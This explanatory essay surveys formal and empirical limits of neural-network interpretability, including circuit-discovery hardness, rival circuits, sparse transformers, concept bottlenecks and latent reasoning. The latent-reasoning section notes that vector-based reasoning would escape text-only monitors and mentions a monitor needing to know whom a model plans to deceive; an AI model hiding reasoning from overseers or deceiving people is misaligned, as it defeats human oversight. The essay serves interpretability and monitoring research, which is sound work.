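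To interpret a high score, a researcher therefore has to make an assumption about how the network encodes information, such as by requiring φ to be linear. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps sometimes outscored the model itself, so they may also have learned part of the task. And a linear map would miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

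Testing the map on new cases partly solves this problem. The non-linear map did badly on test sentences containing names that were absent from its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass even a restricted test. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, who showed that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Researchers may therefore start from the same promising part of the network, or from the same promising algorithm, and still reach different explanations.

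The two-neuron network that computes ReLU(x + y) − 2 · ReLU(x + y − 1) is a simple case. Suppose it answers yes when the result is positive. On one account, the first neuron counts the active inputs and the second counts those beyond one. On another, the first neuron detects whether either input is on, the second detects whether both are, and the answer is "either but not both". Both accounts predict the outcome of every swap. For example, if someone copies the first neuron's value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), the network computes 2 − 0 and answers yes. The logical account also predicts yes, since "either" is true and "both" is false.

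This disagreement is harmless because the logical account is just the counting account with less detail. Rival circuits can differ more. A circuit, in this literature, is a part of a network that someone proposes as the cause of a behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two binary inputs and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

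The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which is 1 when an odd number of its terms are 1. The network's output is the exclusive-or of all six components. The duplicates cancel, leaving x₂.

A circuit C is faithful here if C(x) = N(x) for every input x, where C(x) is the output when only C's components remain. Of the 64 possible subsets of components, 16 are faithful. One is v₁ alone, which copies x₂. Another is v₂ and v₄ together, which combine x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₂ to recover x₂. These two circuits share no components and compute the answer differently.

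v₁ is the smallest explanation, but it isn't the whole explanation. Deleting v₂ from the complete network makes the output wrong whenever x₁ is 1, so v₂ is necessary in that network even though v₁ is sufficient. Much of the apparent conflict comes from confusing sufficiency with necessity.

One example is enough to prove that faithful circuits need not be unique. The proof assumes that any circuit that reproduces the output counts as an explanation. A stricter standard, such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that the intermediate steps match the activations, would eliminate some competing circuits. The example doesn't show how many competing circuits a typical behaviour in a language model has, or whether they would lead a safety auditor to different decisions.

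### The cost of finding a circuit

A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10³⁰, so nobody can try them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether any cleverer method could be fast. Their basic problem is to take a network M, an input x and a size limit u, and find a circuit C such that

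|C| ≤ u and C(x) = M(x)

or report that none exists. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, since one only has to run it on x. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can find such circuits in every network without its running time growing faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

Researchers usually prove this by reduction. They start with a problem known to be hard, such as finding a group of points in a graph that are all connected to one another. They show how to turn any graph into a network that has a small circuit exactly when the graph has such a group. A fast way to find small circuits would then solve the graph problem too.

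The problem gets harder if the circuit has to work on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit may then require trying them all. This global version is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe contains harder problems than NP. The table lists some other results.

| What the researcher looks for | On known inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
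| A limited set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A limited set of neurons that carries an output over when patched in | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast | Open |
| A sufficient circuit with one known breaking point | Fast | Open |

The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow or the circuit sought is small. The sufficient-circuit problem is also hard to approximate in several ways, including with methods that may return a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues think circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail elsewhere partly because of the gap between known inputs and all inputs.

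The last row of the table describes a quasi-minimal circuit. To find one, a researcher can put the neurons in some order and look for the point where removing one more breaks the behaviour. The full network works and the empty one does not, so the researcher can halve the range with each test. For a million neurons, about 20 tests are enough. The resulting circuit certainly needs one of its neurons, but many of the others may be unnecessary.

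These theorems are worst-case results, so they guarantee that every fast method fails on some networks, but not that trained language models are among those networks. Computer programs often solve NP-complete problems quickly when the cases have a helpful structure, and researchers can translate the circuit problems for known inputs into a form that such programs accept. Training might produce helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it, since current methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary.

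Some successes with language models are nevertheless encouraging, such as the small groups of neurons for choosing "an" and for addition. Finding a circuit that is useful and small enough to read is easier than proving that no smaller one exists, and people who want to understand or monitor a model rarely need the proof.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Researchers can also prove positive results about particular circuits. The usual methods compare a circuit with the full network on a sample of inputs, so the circuit may fail on an input just outside the sample. Hadad and colleagues use verification software to cover every point in a continuous region Z around the sampled inputs. They require that

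|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

where f_G is the output of the full network, f_C is the output of the circuit and δ is the largest difference they allow. Verification software normally examines one network, so they place a copy of the circuit beside the original, feed both the same input and have the software prove a limit on the difference between their outputs.

A second guarantee covers the components left out of the circuit. Researchers must set these to some value during the test, often zero or the average activation, and a circuit that passes with one value may fail with another. Hadad and colleagues prove that their circuits stay faithful for every set of values that inputs from the region could produce in those components.

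They also distinguish four degrees of minimality, illustrated here with the six-component network.

| Degree of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single component breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
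| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the locally minimal circuit, but removing both does not. This can't happen in networks where adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, so every locally minimal circuit in those networks is also subset-minimal.

Stronger guarantees take more tests. For a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about ten tests, while finding a locally minimal one may take on the order of a million. Each test can be slow because it requires a proof about a whole region.

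In experiments on standard vision models, the method produced circuits with much stronger guarantees than sampling did. Circuits found by sampling could become unfaithful after even infinitesimal changes to the input. The experiments did not include language models, for which Ladner and Althoff could so far prove limits only one layer at a time. A proof of faithfulness also covers only the chosen region and doesn't explain what the circuit's components do, which someone still has to work out.

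### How long a complete explanation has to be

Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that no paragraph could capture what terabytes of weights do. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a formal version of this argument. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function f. Rao treats an explanation as a second, simpler function g that is meant to imitate the model f. His Complexity Gap Theorem is:

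If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is true almost by definition, and it guarantees only one error, which could be on a prompt that nobody will ever write. It doesn't identify the prompt or limit how many errors there are. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This follows if "negligible" means no error on any input, but not if a regulator would accept rare errors that do no harm. Rao also finds that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in one region of the inputs.

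K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes the network's function f, can be much smaller than the file that holds the weights. For example, a program of a few hundred lines can fill a network with billions of pseudo-random weights, so K(f) for that network is tiny. K(f) sets a minimum length for a perfect explanation, but the shortest program may be as unintelligible to a person as a zip file. No general procedure can compute K(f).

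Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation with the quality of the model. Let x be an input, y a correct output, and Q(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y. Let e be a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x, meaning that a fixed program can calculate all the model's output probabilities from e. If |e| is the length of e in bits, then

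−log₂ Q(y | x) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is again a constant. The same relation holds on average over many inputs.

The inequality holds because an explanation can serve as part of a compressed file. Someone with e can calculate the model's probabilities and use them to design a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. The codeword for y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. Together, the explanation and the codeword are enough to reconstruct y, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. The remaining term counts the bits that mark where the explanation ends. If a model predicts complex outputs well, their codewords are short, so its explanation has to be long.

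Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the environment is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short enough to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

That may be good advice, but the inequality is too weak to establish it for ordinary text. A program can always produce y by printing it, so C(y | x) is never much larger than y. An answer of 1,000 plain characters takes at most about 7,000 bits. If the model's name for it takes 2,000 bits, then, ignoring the constant, the inequality requires an explanation of about 5,000 bits, or some 700 characters, which a person can easily read. The requirement could be much larger for images, which contain millions of bits, or if the explanation must also reproduce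 the network's internal activations, an extension that Suzuki and Wang allow. They accept that nobody can calculate the complexity of a realistic environment in practice.

### Limits on computing in superposition

A network can store far more features than it has neurons, but it also has to compute with them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied how large a network must be to do this. In one of their tasks, each output feature is on exactly when two particular input features are both on. In another, the network has to reorder its input features. In both tasks, only a few features are active at a time, and the inputs and outputs are both in superposition.

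For a broad class of such tasks, they proved that computing m features takes at least on the order of

m log m parameters and √(m log m) neurons

A network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Storing m features can take only on the order of log m neurons, far fewer than are needed to compute them.

The proof counts the possible tasks, which are the m! ways to reorder m features. The same network design must handle every task, with only its parameters changing. Each task needs its own parameter settings, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million parameters of eight bits each. A square matrix with that many parameters connects about 1,500 neurons, whereas a network with one neuron per feature would need a million. A longer argument gives a similar bound for networks that make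 some mistakes.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit. It needs on the order of √m · log m neurons and makes no errors, as long as few features are active at once. One of its techniques sends the inputs for each output through a dedicated channel, with the channels in superposition. They report that later work found the same technique in small networks after ordinary training.

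These results are encouraging for interpretability because they limit how many features a network can compute. If that number could grow exponentially with the number of neurons, no dictionary could list all the features. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of the number of features a network computes. For a large language model, this could still mean many billions, though training may not use all of that capacity.

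### Whether a program written by people would escape

A formal limit on explanation should not count as evidence that opacity comes from distributed representation if it applies equally to a program that people wrote line by line, such as a large payroll system. The table shows whether each result passes this test.

| Limit | Does it apply to the payroll system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Some map fits any algorithm to the network | Yes, if enough memory states go unused | The proof needs only freedom to re-encode internal states |
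| Faithful circuits can be rivals | Yes | All six components in the example have clear meanings |
| Small circuits are hard to find | Yes | The difficulty lies in choosing among combinations of parts |
| A much simpler explanation makes an error | Yes | The proof covers every computable function |
| Computing m features takes m log m parameters | Yes, for any program that switches tasks by changing stored settings | The proof counts tasks and ignores how the program works |
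| Computing m features takes √(m log m) neurons | No | This step assumes square weight matrices |

Only the limit on neurons is specific to neural networks, and it concerns how much a network can compute, not how hard it is to interpret. Adler and Shavit's network counts against the strongest claim about distributed codes, because it computes entirely in superposition, yet its designers know what every part does and have proved that it works. The hard cases for circuit discovery support the same point, because researchers construct them and can know what every neuron does, even though finding the smallest circuit is still hard.

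Whether a network distributes concepts across neurons matters indirectly in Sutter and colleagues' result. The payroll system's programmers know how it stores each variable, so they would reject a map that scrambled the whole memory to make some other algorithm fit. Someone who knew that a network had one neuron per concept could likewise insist on reading neurons directly. Researchers don't know in advance how language models encode concepts, so they have to find evidence for a particular encoding, for example by checking whether linear directions keep predicting the effects of new interventions. The difficulty comes from not knowing the encoding, since even a distributed one can be simple to decode.

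The theorems about length can't settle the question either, because K(f) depends only on which output f gives for each input. Two networks that behave identically have the same K(f), even if one uses a perfectly local code and the other a dense one. A theorem supporting architectural opacity would have to compare two such networks and prove that the one with the dense code needs a longer explanation, or takes longer to explain, whatever tools the reader has.

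## Whether a different architecture would be easier to read

No theorem establishes whether a different architecture would be easier to read, but researchers can come close to an answer by training networks of different designs on the same data and comparing how easy they are to read. If opacity comes from the design, it should differ between these networks.

### Retraining an old image model

When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has since retrained it with architectural improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He kept the model's size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

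He blames the original mess on design problems that made the later layers "overflow". InceptionV1 was hard to train by modern standards. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* notes that it predates batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and the now-common optimiser Adam. Accounts of the improved model differ. Cammarata describes an upgraded InceptionV1, while a Chinese trade-press article, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, credits the 99% to modern designs such as ConvNeXt. A ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in many ways, so comparing the two could not isolate which change was responsible.

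To judge what an image neuron detects, researchers often start with noise and adjust the pixels until the neuron responds strongly. This process can take shortcuts. InceptionV1's training images included many cats and dogs, so the synthetic pictures tended to fill up with whiskers and fur. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata's team made the process follow the way activation builds up on real images. The team also looked at what pushes each neuron below zero. The cat-and-car neuron also responds to the V-shaped jets from a fireboat, while round things such as wheels suppress it.

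The better tools account for some of the improvement, since they also made the original InceptionV1 look much more interpretable. But the design matters too, because Cammarata still gets messy deep layers when he retrains the original architecture. Separating the two effects would require the same judges to apply the same tools to both versions without knowing which was which.

Cammarata trained the improved model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found it legible at every size. A small version might have one neuron for cars where a large one would have separate neurons for many kinds of car. He also cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. No connection bypassed this layer, so all information had to pass through the ten neurons. All ten were readable but broader, and one had merged ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a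 shortage of neurons makes networks pack unrelated features together, it should have done so here.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks packed in extra features only when those features were rarely active. Curves appear in almost every photograph, so the theory also predicts that a network short of space would lose fine distinctions between them. A language model has to store a vast number of facts that seldom come up, which are much better candidates for packing.

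There are other reasons to doubt that the result carries over to language models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into about 1,000 named categories, so neurons near its output are likely to match things that people have names for. For language models, Cammarata relies on audits of existing networks, which don't compare one design with another. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. A change of design can also make a network look more interpretable without making it much more so. An activation function called SoLU made more of a transformer's neurons interpretable, but it seemed to hide other features by shrinking them, and a later rescaling step restored them.

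### Setting most weights to zero

The most thorough experiment on language models changed how their parts connect. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, tightening the limit as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. (Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, since nearly all their weights are nonzero.)

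Under this limit, distributed codes use up more of the allowed nonzero weights. If a concept is spread over 100 numbers in the residual stream, a neuron may need 100 nonzero weights to read it, compared with one if a single number holds the concept. The limit also makes individual numbers more likely to be meaningful, because rotating the stream's coordinates, which is harmless in an ordinary transformer, would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

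Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each requiring a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed each activation outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

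Part of this reduction follows from what they measured. In an ordinary model, nearly every possible connection between two components exists, so a circuit with the same number of components will have more connections. The better evidence is that the researchers could explain some of the circuits completely. One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. One neuron in the first MLP is positive for either kind of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
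2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value. It copies a positive or negative number to the last position, and the sign determines which mark the model writes.

The full diagram has 12 nodes and nine connections. The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even these parts do other things that the explanation leaves out. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

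A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's reading over all the preceding text, and takes a high average to mean the list is nested. Suppose the detector reads 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and their tests confirmed it. They also found the mistake in ordinary models of similar ability, where nobody had looked for it before.

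The researchers took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits by hand, and they had chosen these tasks because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined connections one by one in Gao and colleagues' coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the ordinary model Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. Only nonzero weights are worth counting, because a weight of zero is trivially easy to explain.

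For a model of a given total size, increasing sparsity by leaving fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. But Gao and colleagues could not preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas ordinary language models have billions. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. During training, they still had to compute updates for the weights they set to zero, so if one weight in 1,000 were nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights would have 10 billion weights to process.

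One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every attention step and MLP. Part of the training objective was to match the dense model's output when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through. The results are preliminary. Each bridge is also a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it could introduce the same reconstruction errors, which would make the sparse model a less reliable guide to the dense one.

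### Passing everything through a list

Other designs restrict what can pass from one part of the network to the next, without changing the connections. Codebook features, introduced in 2023, do this with a fixed list of learned vectors called codes. At each codebook layer, the network finds the few codes closest to the current activation and passes on only their sum. If it chooses eight codes from a list of 10,000, their identities carry about 91 bits. An ordinary activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits.

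A sparse autoencoder leaves part of the activation unexplained, and the network can still use that part. A codebook removes the unexplained part, so a reader who knows which codes were active knows everything the codebook passes to the next layer. The codes may still be hard to understand, since nothing forces each one to stand for a single idea, though many turned out to be interpretable. But according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such designs, researchers have reported results only for fairly small models and a limited set of tasks.

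Concept bottleneck models use a list that people can read from the start. One part of the network, g, converts the input x into scores for named concepts, and another part, f, predicts the output y from those scores alone:

y = f(g(x))

For a film review, the concepts might include "praises the acting" and "complains about the length". Anyone can see which concepts the prediction relied on, and can change a concept's score to see how the prediction changes. According to the survey, these models often lose accuracy because the bottleneck discards useful information that no concept on the list covers. Some designs add a second pathway for the missing information, which may restore accuracy, but the labels don't describe what passes through it.

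In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built language models of this kind for classifying and generating text. Their classifiers were competitive with ordinary ones and sometimes better. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applied the idea to amino-acid sequences, training models with up to 3 billion parameters and more than 700 concepts. These models predicted sequences about as well as conventional ones, so a bottleneck need not make predictions much worse. However, the method requires training data annotated with its concepts. Biologists already have names for many properties of proteins, but nobody has a comparable list for everything that people write about.

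The largest such model so far is Steerling, a language model with over 100,000 concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes earlier designs, including the protein models, as substantially smaller, and sets a goal of millions of concepts. Steerling is additive, so each concept contributes separately to the prediction and a reader can see how much.

A readable bottleneck doesn't make the rest of the network readable. The part that computes the concept scores is usually an ordinary network, so a reader may know that "praises the acting" was active without knowing why. A score can also carry information beyond its label. If the classifier gives "praises the acting" slightly different values for reviews from different newspapers, later layers can learn to use the difference. Researchers therefore have to test a concept bottleneck's labels by intervention, as they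 do with probes.

### Reasoning without text

Some designers are moving in the opposite direction. Written reasoning is slow because the model produces it one token at a time. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes two kinds of model that avoid this. One feeds vectors back into itself in place of words. The other, called a looped or recurrent-depth model, runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes anything.

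*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general form of the first kind:

hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ), and then eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here F is the transformer, x is the prompt, and hₜ is the vector at the last position, called a latent thought. The function g either leaves this vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation, and the result becomes the next input. After a set number of steps, the model returns to ordinary text. Researchers usually train such models on written reasoning. COCONUT replaces more of the text with vectors as training proceeds, while CODI learns to compress the text into vectors.

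Both kinds of model undermine the argument that long reasoning has to pass through text. An ordinary 32-layer transformer would have to write three tokens to get through 100 serial steps. COCONUT could pass on three vectors instead, and a looped model could run its 32 layers four times before writing anything. A vector of 4,096 numbers can also hold thousands of times as much information as a token. A monitor that reads only text would see just the question and the answer. The model's reasoning would therefore be hidden from prompting, but not necessarily from probing, because someone with the weights could still record every vector.

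The simplest way to read a latent thought is to pass it through the model's output layer and see which words score highest. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) did something similar at each thinking step of a latent reasoning model, using sums with one-digit answers. The right digit rose in the ranking over successive steps when the model answered correctly, but tended to fluctuate or drift when it answered wrongly. This shows an answer forming, but such simple sums involve little intermediate reasoning to find.

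*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports that on longer problems, the output layer recovers only fragments of the latent reasoning. The study instead paired its model with a decoder, a separate network that converts latent thoughts into written reasoning. The decoded text contained every intermediate result in the right order on about half of the questions, more than the researchers could recover from any comparison model.

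They also checked whether the decoded text matched what the model was doing. They used pairs of questions that differed in one intermediate value, such as a question about three boxes of four pencils and the same question with five boxes. The decoded reasoning usually contained the changed value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than in the other models. This is good evidence that the decoder was not just writing a plausible solution, though half of the questions lacked a complete reading.

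Decoders can invent details here too. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) replaces the continuous vectors with discrete codes and translates the codes into text. The translations followed the correct mathematical steps, but sometimes replaced "Eliza" with "Ethan" or "meters" with "miles". The paper calls such errors inconsequential, which is true in a maths problem, but a safety monitor may need to know which person a model plans to deceive.

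Causal tests are also encouraging. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) used probes to find directions in latent thoughts, then adjusted the thoughts along those directions while the model ran. The model's reasoning improved without any change to its weights, so the directions affect the computation. But a direction that improves accuracy need not correspond to a step that anyone could write down. It might simply make the reasoning more careful. None of these studies shows that continuous reasoning is unreadable, but they do show that people have to build and test a translator to recover what a written chain of thought would have put into words, even if inaccurately.

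### Readable networks and competitive ones

The sparse transformers refute the claim that every trained neural network is opaque. They learned their algorithms in training, without anyone specifying them, and people could then explain some of those algorithms down to the individual weights. But these models are poor evidence that distributed codes are readable, because the limit on weights discourages such codes. Someone who blames distributed codes for opacity could even cite the sparse transformers as support, since a network became easier to read when its designers discouraged those codes.

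Gao and colleagues kept the standard layout of attention heads and MLPs but changed which weights training could use, and that was enough to produce much simpler circuits. This supports the narrower claim by Barez and colleagues that ordinary transformers are hard to read because nothing in their design stops training from mixing concepts. On this evidence, some of the opacity depends on choices that engineers could make differently.

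A developer competing to build the most capable model won't adopt a readable design that needs far more computing power for the same performance. If every readable design has this drawback, the leading models will stay hard to read even though readable ones are possible. The sparse transformers fit this prediction, and the appeal of latent reasoning suggests that pursuing efficiency could make future models harder to read than current ones.

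Cammarata's results suggest the opposite, because InceptionV1 became readable through changes that engineers had adopted to improve learning. According to 雷峰网, he expects better models to be easier to interpret in general. The two sets of results are compatible because Cammarata asks whether each neuron has a recognisable meaning, while Gao and colleagues ask whether a person can follow every connection that produces an answer. Better training might make a network's neurons clearer as a side effect and still leave far too many connections to follow. inneratom-ai found that larger language models use a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them.

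The large amount of compute that sparse transformers need may also be partly temporary. Current chips are built to multiply dense matrices and gain little from scattered zeros, so different hardware could narrow the gap, as could a better training method. To show that competitive models have to be opaque, researchers would need to compare readable and ordinary designs at several sizes, with the same compute and the same standard of explanation. The results would support the claim if the readable designs fell further behind as compute increased, and weaken it if they caught up.
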